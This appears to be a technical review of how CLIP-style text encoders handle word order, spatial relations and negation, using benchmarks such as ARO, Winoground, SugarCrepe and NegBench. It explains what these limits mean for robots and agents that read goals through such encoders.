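# Word order and negation in CLIP-style text encoders that give robots and agents their goals

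## What is a contrastive text encoder, and how do robots and agents use one to read a goal?

A contrastive text encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). Training places a caption's vector near the vector of its own image and far from those of other images. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 to recognise things in photographs from their names alone. Robotics researchers began using it within the year because it lets a user name a target in ordinary words without collecting labelled pictures of it.

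In such a robot, the text encoder is the goal encoder, the part of an agent that turns an instruction into the vector the rest of the agent treats as its goal. If it produced exactly the same vector for two instructions with opposite meanings, no later component could distinguish them. When the vectors differ slightly, the outcome depends on how later components handle small differences, which varies a good deal between designs.

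### How CLIP learns to match text and images

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query. On these pairs they trained two networks together from scratch, one for images and one for text. Both end in a linear projection into the same space, so an image vector and a text vector have the same number of entries and a single formula can compare them. That formula is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

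$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals their dot product.

Training runs in batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768 for CLIP. Each batch allows N² pairings of an image with a caption, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image i and caption j. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

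$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image i, out of all N captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the correct image for caption i. Radford and colleagues give the loss as pseudocode. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), which uses CLIP for perception in simulated agents playing a naming game, gives it as a sum of cross-entropies. The formula above shows those cross-entropies written out in full.

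The temperature τ is a learned number that sets how strongly a small difference in cosine similarity affects the captions' probabilities. It starts at 0.07, and the training code caps 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a caption whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times as probable (e⁵). Cosine scores therefore can't be read as percentages, because two nearly equal scores can correspond to very different probabilities.

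The sum in the denominator is the important part of the formula for word order and negation. The wrong captions in that sum belong to whatever other images are in the batch. To lower the loss, the text encoder must separate "a dog chasing a cat" from unrelated captions, such as ones about harbours or birthday cakes. Separating it from "a cat chasing a dog" hardly changes the loss unless that caption is in the same batch, which will be rare.

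The method's history supports this. Radford and colleagues first trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted a bag of words, meaning which words occur, regardless of order or grammar. Replacing prediction with the contrastive objective made learning another four times faster. They chose the contrastive method for this efficiency, which they measured on a test where naming the object is enough. The final text encoder is still a transformer, which can take word order into account.

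### One vector for the sentence, or one for each token

The base version of that transformer has 12 layers and 63 million parameters. It splits a sentence into at most 76 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at the start and end. Each token has its own vector, which every layer updates with information from the tokens before it. The end marker comes last, so its vector can draw on the whole sentence. CLIP takes this vector from the highest layer, normalises it and projects it into the shared space. The result is the pooled embedding, the single vector that represents the sentence.

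The comparison with images doesn't use the other token vectors. A robot designer can still pass them to a policy, which then receives a list in sentence order with a separate entry for "not". But the training loss never scored those entries directly, so they may not contain the information a reader would expect.

Word order affects the computation because each token's vector depends on the tokens before it. The encoder therefore processes "the block left of the bowl" and "the bowl left of the block" differently. Only experiments can determine how much of that difference remains in the pooled embedding.

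### A red block, a blue block and a bowl

A table might hold, from left to right, a red block, a bowl and a blue block. A bag of words is enough to interpret "Pick up the blue block", but not some other instructions.

"Not the blue block" refers to everything under consideration except the blue block. Here that means the red block or the bowl, and the robot may take either, unless the speaker has already limited the choice to blocks, which leaves only the red one. A system that scores objects has to rank the blue block last. If the phrase's vector is close to the vector for "the blue block" because the two phrases share most of their words, the system will tend to rank the blue block first, which is worse than choosing at random.

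"Everything except the blue block" covers the same two objects, but here the robot must take both the red block and the bowl and then stop. Even a perfect ranking is not enough for this, because the system also needs a cutoff between the last wanted object and the unwanted one. Both phrases are negated instructions, which exclude something with "not", "without", "except" or a similar word.

"The block that is left of the bowl" makes the block the thing to pick up and uses the bowl only to locate it, so the answer is the red block. If the same words are rearranged into "the bowl that is left of the block", the answer is the bowl, which stands to the left of the blue block. A bag-of-words encoder represents both phrases identically, so it must get at least one of them wrong. Matching can also fail on the image side, because a close-up of the red block does not show where the bowl is.

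Misreading a goal is serious because a skilled policy (the function that maps an agent's observations and goal to actions) will then carry out the wrong task competently. The arm smoothly grasps the blue block and sets it down in the bowl, and nothing in its motion looks wrong.

### Four ways to use the vector as a goal

The simplest design divides the scene into regions or objects, computes the cosine similarity between each one's embedding and the instruction's, and sends the robot to the one that scores highest. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in three dimensions in *Distilled Feature Fields Enable Few-Shot Language-Guided Manipulation*, steering a gripper towards the parts of a scene whose CLIP features match the text.

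Systems of this type are still appearing. *LensDFF* (2025) aims at the same kind of language-guided grasping without separate training for every scene. *TRACKGRAPH* (2026) builds a map of objects and stores several CLIP vectors for each, one per tracked view. It ranks the objects for a text query by each object's best match over all its views. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) stores two vectors per object, one from a tight crop and one from a crop widened by 20% of the image width. The robot compares the task text with the tight crops first and uses the wider ones only if no tight crop scores above a threshold. The wider crop could show the bowl next to the red block, but the text vector would still have to record which of them is the target.

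**Similarity as reward.** In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a high reward, which somebody has to define. An easy way to define it is to use CLIP's cosine similarity between the current camera image and a sentence describing the goal. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to kneel from the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling".

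Work on this continues, mostly with the similarity as a supplement. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) add it to a hand-written reward for simulated robots. Their goal sentences describe a finished state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", and a penalty applies while the view still resembles the starting state. On frames from successive stages of five tasks, their score was 72% accurate at recognising forward progress, compared with 67% for the best alternative, which used a larger model to caption the frames. The margin is small, and they call the test a mini benchmark. The speed is more impressive, because the agent needs a reward at every step and their method takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 2 seconds for captioning.

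*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) applies the idea to agents that must also keep a cost within bounds. It averages the similarity to a group of positive prompts and, separately, to a group of negative prompts. The positive score raises the reward, and the negative score helps set the weight on the cost. The arithmetic handles exclusion, so the encoder does not have to handle a "not". *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses the plain CLIP reward as a baseline for a newer reward model.

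**Text in place of an image goal.** CLIP puts images and sentences in one space, so an agent can be trained with image goals and then given text goals. Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *ZSON*, trained a navigation agent to reach places shown in goal images, which needs no labels, and at test time gave it the CLIP vector of a phrase such as "bathroom sink" instead. The agent is given no text vectors during training, so it can't learn how the word "not" changes them, and it can't learn this from goal images either because no photograph shows "not the blue block".

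More recent designs tend to convert the sentence into an image, or a representation like an image's, and use that as the goal. The Minecraft agent *STEVE-1* (2023) uses a learned component to convert text into a visual-style goal vector. *RANa* (2025) retrieves a picture from a database of 50,000 and gives it to an agent that takes images as goals. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) trains a small network on 40,000 simulated scenes. The network takes the current view and a sentence, and predicts the internal representation that a goal photograph would otherwise supply. Its sentence vector comes from a text-only encoder, not from CLIP.

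*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the direct comparison but changes the encoder. Its planner predicts the future that would follow from each candidate movement and executes the movement whose predicted video has the highest cosine similarity to the instruction. With an 8-billion-parameter video-language embedding model, it solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with new instructions and images. To compare encoders without prediction error, Li, Feng and colleagues also gave the planner the true future of every candidate. The 8-billion-parameter model then reached 93%, a 2-billion-parameter version 33%, and a CLIP-style video encoder 0%. These results suggest that the encoder limits how reliable a cosine score can be. They don't show that grammar alone caused the CLIP-style encoder's failure, because the tasks mix spatial relations and colours with world knowledge about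 landmarks, animals and numbers.

A robot or agent can feed the text vector into a learned policy along with camera features, without computing a similarity score. Training on demonstrations or rewards determines how the policy uses the vector. *CLIPORT* (2021) feeds a sentence vector of 1,024 numbers into a pick-and-place policy trained on demonstrations. A policy may be able to use a difference between two instructions that is too small to change a ranking of images, provided that using it improves performance in training.

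Several recent systems use a text encoder this way. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) passes the output of a frozen CLIP text encoder, one whose weights stay fixed, through a small trainable network and joins the result to the other features at each time step. *PRISM* (2026) lets the policy attend to language tokens from a frozen CLIP text encoder, and reports success rates of 78–92% on four real-world tasks with 25 demonstrations per command. With so few tasks, a policy can do well just by telling whole sentences apart. *Can Pretrained Vision-Language Embeddings Alone Guide Robot Navigation?* (2025) used commands that give a colour and a direction, such as a red ball to the robot's left. *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid system, takes only an object name as text and encodes it with dino.txt, another network with matched image and text spaces.

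Some robots combine these uses. The indoor drone *AION* (2026) scores each patch of its camera image against the name of the target object, and the resulting similarity map guides a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

A robot that uses CLIP does not necessarily use it to read the instruction. *Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) builds navigation agents on CLIP's image encoder. Depending on the task, these agents receive the goal as the index number of an object category, as coordinates, or as an image of how the room should look. Only a variant built to find unseen objects uses the text encoder. *Force2Act* (2026) encodes its images with CLIP and its instruction with T5, a model trained on text alone. *OpenSplatGraph* (2026) tests two ways of finding an object in a 3D map: CLIP similarity, and giving a language model written descriptions of the objects.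 *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) traces a line of work from CLIPORT to vision-language-action models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA. Vision-language-action models are robot policies built on a pretrained model that processes images and text together, then trained further to output actions. They receive the instruction as a sequence of tokens rather than as a single sentence vector.

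## How much do word order and relations count when these encoders match text to images?

Word order and relations count for very little when two captions contain the same words. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark that the claim that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words is based on. The benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), has more than 50,000 test cases.

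### Relations, attributes and order in ARO

The relation test uses photographs from Visual Genome, where people have labelled the objects and how they relate. Each case pairs one picture with two captions, such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". The model passes if it gives the true caption the higher score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cropped each picture to the smallest box that holds both objects, and dropped relations such as "next to", which mean the same in both directions. That left 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. The attribute test has 28,748 cases and swaps adjectives instead, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing scores 50% on either test.

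The order test is cruder. It scrambles each human-written caption from two photograph collections, COCO and Flickr30k, in four ways: shuffling only the nouns and adjectives, shuffling all the other words, rearranging blocks of three words, or shuffling the words inside those blocks. The model has to pick the real caption out of five, so guessing scores 20%.

CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations, 61% on verbs and 62% on attributes. It scored 46% on word order with COCO captions and 59% with Flickr30k captions.

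CLIP's average spatial score overstates its performance because it gives every relation equal weight, so "beneath", with 10 pictures, counts as much as "to the left of", with 7,741. Left and right together make up almost two-thirds of all the relation cases, and CLIP scored 49% on each. If every picture counts equally, its spatial score falls to about 50%. No other model in the comparison scored above 52% on left and right, not even NegCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained on captions with swapped words. The verb average is also unreliable, because many of the verbs have only 10 to 20 pictures. A robot that has to find the block left of the bowl must tell left from right, and its task may be harder than the test, in which both objects were always in view.

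The order scores are well above chance, so scrambling a caption must change its text vector. A true bag of words would give the caption and its scrambled versions the same score. But these results don't establish that CLIP uses word order to identify who is doing what in the scene. CLIP may simply give higher scores to text that resembles ordinary captions, which would help it on this test whatever the picture showed.

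### Why training does not reward word order

Before ARO, researchers mostly tested these models on retrieval: finding the right caption for a picture, or the right picture for a caption, in a large collection. CLIP did well at this. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that retrieval hardly needs word order, so they shuffled the words of every caption in the COCO and Flickr30k test sets and retested the same models.

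CLIP's top-ranked caption was correct for 50.3% of COCO pictures when the captions were intact, and still correct for 34.1% when all the words were shuffled. The test set has 5,000 pictures, so a random pick would be correct about once in 5,000 tries. On the smaller Flickr30k set, shuffling the words lowered CLIP's score from 78.4% to 58.7%. BLIP, a model that also lets text and image features interact inside the network, fell from 81.4% to 69.0% on COCO. When the pictures were cut into nine patches and those were shuffled instead of the words, CLIP scored 28.4% on COCO.

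Shuffling the words reduced CLIP's correct answers on COCO by about a third. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call most of these losses marginal, which understates CLIP's. Some of that loss may come from the strangeness of the shuffled text rather than from missing information about who did what. CLIP lost less, scoring 42.0%, when only the nouns and adjectives were shuffled and the other words stayed in place. For the explanation, the size of the loss matters less than how much retrieval still succeeds after shuffling.

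CLIP's contrastive loss is a retrieval task within each batch, so the same shortcut works in training, and the encoder gains little by learning word order. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, add that long captions make the shortcut easier. A caption that lists a dozen things will rarely fit two pictures in the batch. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match this way, because plenty of pictures contain a couch and something else that is red.

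This explanation is plausible, but the shuffling experiment tests it only indirectly, because it used models that had finished training. An earlier experiment, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite, supports it more directly. Tejankar and colleagues trained contrastive models on bags of words instead of captions, and these models classified images almost as well as models trained on captions.

### Winoground's stricter scoring

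Each ARO case has only one picture, so a model can pass by preferring the caption that sounds better. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) had already prevented this by using two pictures and two captions per example, with the same words in both captions. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Specialists in language and vision wrote the 400 examples by hand.

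Winoground has three scores. The text score requires the model to choose the right caption for each of the two pictures, and the image score requires it to choose the right picture for each of the two captions. The group score requires both. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of picture i and caption j, where matching numbers mark the correct pairs. The model then earns the group score when

$$\min(s_{00},s_{11})>\max(s_{01},s_{10})$$

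In other words, both correct pairings must beat both wrong ones. With random scores this happens one time in six.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

CLIP's image score is below chance, as one would expect from a model that ignores word order. Such a model would give both captions nearly the same vector and therefore choose the same picture for both. That always fails, whereas independent guesses succeed a quarter of the time. Thrush and colleagues saw this pattern most clearly when both pictures came from the same photo series, where CLIP's group score was 0%.

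The image score is the relevant one for a robot that picks its target by similarity, because the robot compares one phrase with several views. A robot that shared CLIP's tendency to score the same picture higher for both phrases in a pair would still choose correctly about half the time, because that picture matches one of the phrases. A developer who tested only that phrase would not notice the problem.

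CLIP's text score also varied with the type of swap. It was 35% when the captions swapped objects and 23% when they swapped relation words such as verbs, adjectives or prepositions. It was 81% on a group of 26 examples in which the words change their part of speech, as in "fire truck" and "truck fire". Those captions are short and name quite different things, so the high score is weak evidence that CLIP tracks roles.

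Winoground, however, measures more than grammar. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text. Winoground's 400 examples are also too few to give reliable scores for individual relations, which is one reason Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger benchmark.

### The objection that the wrong captions sound wrong

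A caption such as "The grass is eating the horse" is implausible whatever the picture shows, so it can be rejected without looking at the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving the captions from several benchmarks, without the images, to two text-only models. One of them, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. On ARO's attribute test, Vera scored 82.6% and CLIP 61.3%. On the order test with COCO captions, the grammar checker scored 74.3% and CLIP 37.1%, though CLIP's order scores were lower in this rerun than in the original. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, at least one of the text-only models beat all 17 versions of CLIP.

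This undermines high scores more than low ones. BLIP's 88% on ARO's attribute test looks less impressive beside the 83% that Vera reached without a picture. CLIP scored low even though the text offered a shortcut, so the shortcut can't explain its result. However, CLIP may have scored badly because the odd sentences were unlike its training data, and it might do better on normal English.

Hsieh and colleagues' benchmark, SugarCrepe, addresses that doubt. They had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions and checked by hand that each one misdescribed its picture. They then discarded examples until the plausibility and grammar models did no better than chance. For a picture of a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, the older method produces the wrong caption "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant", while SugarCrepe uses "An elephant standing behind a fence looking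 at a woman". SugarCrepe contains 7,512 examples, and people score between 97% and 100% on every type.

On fluent captions, CLIP scored 61% when two objects were swapped and 64% when two attributes were. Its weakness with attributes is therefore nearly as great as ARO found, and its weakness with objects is only slightly less than the one ARO found for relations. Hsieh and colleagues left out a test of word order alone because a scrambled caption is never good English. Researchers still report results on ARO's order test, as in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), but a model could score well on it just by detecting which caption is grammatical.

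SugarCrepe also tests captions with replaced words, which even a bag-of-words model could detect. CLIP scored 91% when the wrong caption named a different object, 80% for a different attribute and 69% for a different relation, such as "standing" for "sitting". *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) found a similar ranking with a larger CLIP model and pairs of pictures that differed in one element. That model chose the right picture 89% of the time when the object differed, 87% when the subject did and 81% when the verb did. Calling CLIP a bag of words therefore understates its weakness on relations, because it makes poor use of word order and also gives relation words less weight than nouns.

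Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) raised the same objection to SugarCrepe in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. They trained a text-only model on web captions and tested it on SugarCrepe without the pictures. It scored 75% on swapped objects and 77% on swapped attributes, well above CLIP. SugarCrepe had been filtered with two particular models, which removed only the clues those models could detect. They recommend scoring several pictures and captions together, as Winoground does.

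### Has scale or newer data closed the gap?

Scaling up has helped these encoders with objects, but not with roles. The table compares the 2021 CLIP model with the largest model in Hsieh and colleagues' comparison, which comes from LAION, a group that trains open versions of CLIP. LAION's model has about 17 times as many parameters and trained on five times as many image-text pairs. The last column gives scores for the better of Hsieh and colleagues' two text-only models on ARO, and for Udandarao and colleagues' model on SugarCrepe.

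| Test | Guessing | CLIP (2021) | LAION's largest | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50% | 51% | 52% | 62% |
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 61% | 62% | 83% |
| ARO, order (COCO) | 20% | 37% | 25% | 74% |
| ARO, order (Flickr30k) | 20% | 47% | 30% | 76% |
| SugarCrepe, object replaced | 50% | 91% | 97% | 58% |
| SugarCrepe, relation replaced | 50% | 69% | 75% | 74% |
| SugarCrepe, objects swapped | 50% | 61% | 62% | 75% |
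| SugarCrepe, attributes swapped | 50% | 64% | 75% | 77% |

Attribute scores on fluent captions rose by 11 points. Scores on swapped objects hardly changed, and with only 246 such examples, a difference of a few points could be noise. Scores on pure word order fell, probably because a better image matcher relies more on content words and less on whether the caption reads normally, but the comparison didn't test this explanation.

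Scale does help models that start very small. DataComp, another project that trains open CLIP models, released four of them, the largest trained on about a thousand times as much data as the smallest. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 57% to 96% on replaced objects, but only from 51% to 65% on swapped objects and from 50% to 67% on swapped attributes.

Newer encoders have also changed the loss. SigLIP, a widely used successor to CLIP from Google, judges each pairing of image and caption separately instead of ranking a whole batch. Pham and colleagues give its loss for a batch of N pairs, which in the notation used for CLIP is

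$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(a\,s_{ij}+b)\big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mismatched one, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a and b are learned. The formula changes the penalty for a mistake, but not the captions used in training. Pham and colleagues therefore say that training with this loss alone still gives a bag-of-words representation.

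SigLIP 2, released in 2025, shows the same weakness on attributes. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports results for its base version on BiSCoR, a benchmark scored in the same three ways as Winoground. On natural images, SigLIP 2 chose the right captions 72.8% of the time but the right images only 24.6% of the time, which is about chance. Its group score was 23.4%. On controlled images, its group scores were 8.3% for size, 5.2% for quantity, 2.8% for colour and 1.1% for material, all below the 16.7% expected by chance. The difference between choosing captions and choosing images matters for robots, because a test of caption choice alone would have made SigLIP 2 look competent. These figures come from development runs of the smallest kind of model, and they do not cover relations or word order alone.

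Better scores from newer models also call for caution. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that many improved encoders train on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's pictures and captions. It prefers a harder version, SugarCrepe++, which adds a second correct caption in different words. Both correct captions must score above the wrong one, so a model can't pass just by choosing the caption with the most familiar wording. Random guessing succeeds a third of the time.

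Comparing words with parts of the image, instead of comparing one vector with another, also doesn't help on its own. In *BindCLIP* (2026), every variant that pooled the similarities between single words and image patches scored below ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe. Each word can match whichever patch fits it best, and two captions can match the same patch without penalty. The total then reflects whether something red and a cube are both present, but not whether the cube is the red thing.

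## What do these encoders make of "not", "without" and "except"?

CLIP-style encoders mostly ignore "not" and "without" when they match text to images, and naming an excluded object still makes pictures of it match the text better. Nobody appears to have tested "except".

Some benchmarks are poor tests of negation. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that every negated caption in two early benchmarks, CREPE and CC-Neg, was false. A model could do well on them by rejecting any caption that contained "not", without using the image. Another benchmark, VALSE, avoids this flaw but uses only the word "no" and tests only whether an object is present.

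### NegBench and its two tasks

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues built NegBench to include true negated captions and more varied wording. It has about 79,000 test cases in 18 variations, using photographs from COCO and VOC2007 in which people have labelled the objects, as well as artificial images, video clips and chest X-rays. For each photograph, they listed objects that are present and absent objects that would fit the scene, such as a fork at a table where people are making pies. They put these into sentence templates and had a language model write paraphrases.

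The retrieval task adds a negated statement, such as "There is no fork in the image", to a picture's ordinary caption. The model searches the whole collection with the longer caption and succeeds if the right picture is among its top five results.

The multiple-choice task offers four captions for one picture. The correct caption may affirm something ("This image includes A"), negate something ("This image does not include B") or do both ("This image includes A but not B"). The wrong captions describe an absent object as present or a present one as absent.

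Most models scored about 25% on the multiple-choice task, which is the score expected from guessing. The original CLIP had the best result, 39% on COCO, but that figure is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives CLIP 16% on COCO without explaining the difference, and *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 24%.

Larger and newer models did no better. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement across three sizes of CLIP, from 86 million to 632 million parameters. Two newer encoders, SigLIP and AIMV2, did not beat the original CLIP. Kim and colleagues tested nine encoders, including three versions of SigLIP 2, and all scored between 24% and 32% on the COCO questions.

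On chest X-rays, negation lowered the accuracy of two medical models, BioMedCLIP by 15.8% and CONCH by 33.2%. These are probably percentage points, because Alhamoud and colleagues also describe CLIP's fall from 54.8% to 48.0% in retrieval as a drop of 6.8%. The control and negated questions also differ in more than the word "not". In the control question, the model chooses between two different conditions, lung opacity and atelectasis (a collapsed lung). In the negated question, it chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and the same sentence with "not", so an encoder that ignores "not" has almost no basis for choosing. CONCH's developers built it for pathology, which mostly means microscope images of tissue, so its result is weaker evidence about X-ray software than the size of the drop suggests.

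### Affirmation bias

CLIP scored near 25%, about what guessing would give, but its errors followed a pattern. On VOC2007 it answered 82% of the questions correctly when the right caption was affirmative and only 3% when it was negated. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias, meaning that the model treats a negated statement as if it affirmed the thing it names.

One of their questions shows a scene with a motorbike and no person. The correct caption is "There is no person in this image", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not feature a motorbike". An encoder that ignores "no" and "not" and matches only content words will choose the wrong caption, because it mentions the motorbike. The same happens on nearly every question of this type, which is why CLIP scored 3% and not the 25% expected from guessing. Despite its name, affirmation bias makes a model choose negated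 captions too often, as most of the CLIP models in the comparison did.

The same tendency explains the overall score. About a third of the questions have an affirmative answer, so getting 82% of those right adds about 27 points to the total. Kim and colleagues put CLIP's total on VOC2007 at 27.2%. If the question types are split the same way in VOC2007, CLIP got almost all the other questions wrong, including those with captions of the form "A but not B".

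The image encoder does not seem to be the obstacle, because LLaVA, a chat model that joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model, did much better on the same questions. Alhamoud and colleagues also compared text vectors alone, using 24 affirmative and 24 negated wordings for each object. When they projected the vectors onto the main directions of variation, CLIP's affirmative and negated captions overlapped, while those of a text-only encoder separated clearly. This projection discards most of the dimensions, so CLIP's vectors could still contain some trace of "not". In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues did find a direction associated with negation inside the text encoder.

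### What retrieval scores measure

NegBench's retrieval results are much less dramatic, with modest losses on negated captions even though the models apparently can't interpret "not". CLIP found the right COCO picture for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones, and two other versions of CLIP lost 7.6 and 7.7 percentage points.

The wording of the queries may explain why CLIP loses only a few points. One query describes pies on a table, a person by a wall, and pots and pans on that wall, then adds that there is no fork. An encoder can ignore that last clause and still find the picture from the rest of the description. The few points CLIP does lose may come from the distracting word "fork".

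The artificial images make this harder. They come in pairs that differ in one object, such as an armadillo with a cactus and an armadillo without one. On these pairs, NegCLIP, the version of CLIP retrained on captions with swapped words, lost 23 points, and ConCLIP, a version trained specifically on negation, lost 18.

Sammani and colleagues argue that retrieval scores can't show whether a model understood a negation, for two reasons. First, the benchmark accepts only one picture per query as correct. Many COCO pictures fit "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight", but the score counts all but one of them as errors. Second, a damaged model can satisfy an exclusion by accident, as when ConCLIP returned pictures of a toilet, which contain no fridge, for "A kitchen with no fridge".

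Their alternative uses Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, as a judge. A language model turns each query into two yes-or-no questions. For the kitchen query, these would be whether the picture shows a kitchen and whether it contains a fridge. The judge answers the second question only if the picture passes the first, and the encoder gets credit only if both answers are right.

The table shows results for the top-ranked picture on NegBench, using the largest judge. The fourth column is the third divided by the second, and the last is the ordinary retrieval score.

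| Model | Right content | Right content, exclusion met | Share of right-content pictures that meet the exclusion | Labelled picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% | 24% |
| ConCLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% | 26% |
| CLIP trained on NegBench-style captions | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% | 28% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% | 37% |

The ordinary retrieval score counts many acceptable pictures as wrong. CLIP's score rises from 24% to 40% when the judge decides which pictures are acceptable. Both scores rank the four models in the same order. NegCLIP leads because it finds the right scene more often. When the scene is right, the pictures satisfy the exclusion about equally often for all four models, including plain CLIP.

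Most kitchens in a photo collection have no person in them, so a model that ignored "no person" would usually pass, and the 85% shouldn't be taken as evidence that CLIP understands exclusions. Sammani and colleagues don't report how often a model would pass by chance. They also don't report comparing the judge with human raters, although smaller judges from the same family gave similar scores.

They wrote a simpler set of 900 queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", and searched 25,000 pictures. CLIP's top result passed both questions 44.9% of the time, NegCLIP's 46.0% and ConCLIP's 30.7%. The version trained on NegBench-style captions reached 53.1%. NegCLIP's large lead on NegBench almost disappears here, as one would expect if that lead came from matching long descriptions.

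Kim and colleagues address the chance problem by changing the pictures. They say that few pictures in NegBench's retrieval task show both the wanted and the excluded object, so a model that ignores the exclusion does well. In their benchmark, COCO-Confusion, every picture searched contains the wanted object. For "A car is present but no traffic light", some pictures show a car without a traffic light and others show both. The benchmark has 950 pairs of one wanted and one excluded object, with up to 50 pictures of each kind per pair.

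All nine encoders scored between 61% and 63% on these pairs, where 100% means every correct picture ranks above every incorrect one. Kim and colleagues don't give the score for a random ranking. It would be about 50% if the two kinds of picture were equally common, and higher if the correct ones were more common, so 61% could be close to chance. For the car query, the top five results from a large SigLIP 2 model all contained a traffic light.

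### Which wordings have researchers tested?

**"No X" and "does not include X"** have been tested the most. VALSE, like NegBench, tests them, by having the model choose between a caption stating that an object is present and one stating that it is absent. Park and colleagues report that the smallest CLIP model scored 71% on VALSE and the largest 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The captions in both benchmarks describe a picture, whereas a robot is more likely to be told "not the blue block". The closest caption type in NegBench is "This image does not include B", on which CLIP scored 3%.

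NegBench includes the wording **"X but not Y"** in its multiple-choice task, and COCO-Confusion tests it with pictures in which the exclusion matters. Evidence on this wording is the most useful to robot designers, since a robot's camera will often show both objects.

J, Bhatia and Bedathur (2025), in *Answering Multimodal Exclusion Queries with Lightweight Sparse Disentangled Representations*, tested how well CLIP handles "without", using 3,200 pairs of objects from COCO. They gave CLIP the query "Images of A without B" and measured average precision over the first ten results, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards correct pictures near the top. CLIP scored 0.55. The score rose to 0.71 when they instead subtracted an average vector for B from an average vector for A. CLIP can therefore tell A and B apart well enough to score higher, but it doesn't do so when the query uses "without".

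They did not test "Images of A" alone, which would show whether adding "without B" helps or harms. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) reports that comparison for sound, using models that match text with audio clips much as CLIP matches text with images. The queries had the form "male speech without a female voice", and the test measured how far the wanted clip ranked above the unwanted one. Deleting the "without" phrase improved this measure for all four models. In the least affected model, it rose from 31.1 to 50.6. If the same holds for images, a robot that matches by similarity would do better with the exclusion deleted.

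**Negated actions and attributes.** Park and colleagues took phrases such as "a man with a beard not riding an elephant" from RefCOCOg, a collection in which people describe one object so that someone else can find it in the picture. Each phrase comes with crops of two things of the same kind from the same photograph, and the model must score the correct crop higher. This is close to what a robot does when it picks a target by similarity. CLIP models scored 57–59% and SigLIP models 62–63%, against 50% for guessing. The test has only 440 examples. CLIP's result is clearly above chance but not by much, and some of its success may come from words outside the negation, such as "with a beard".

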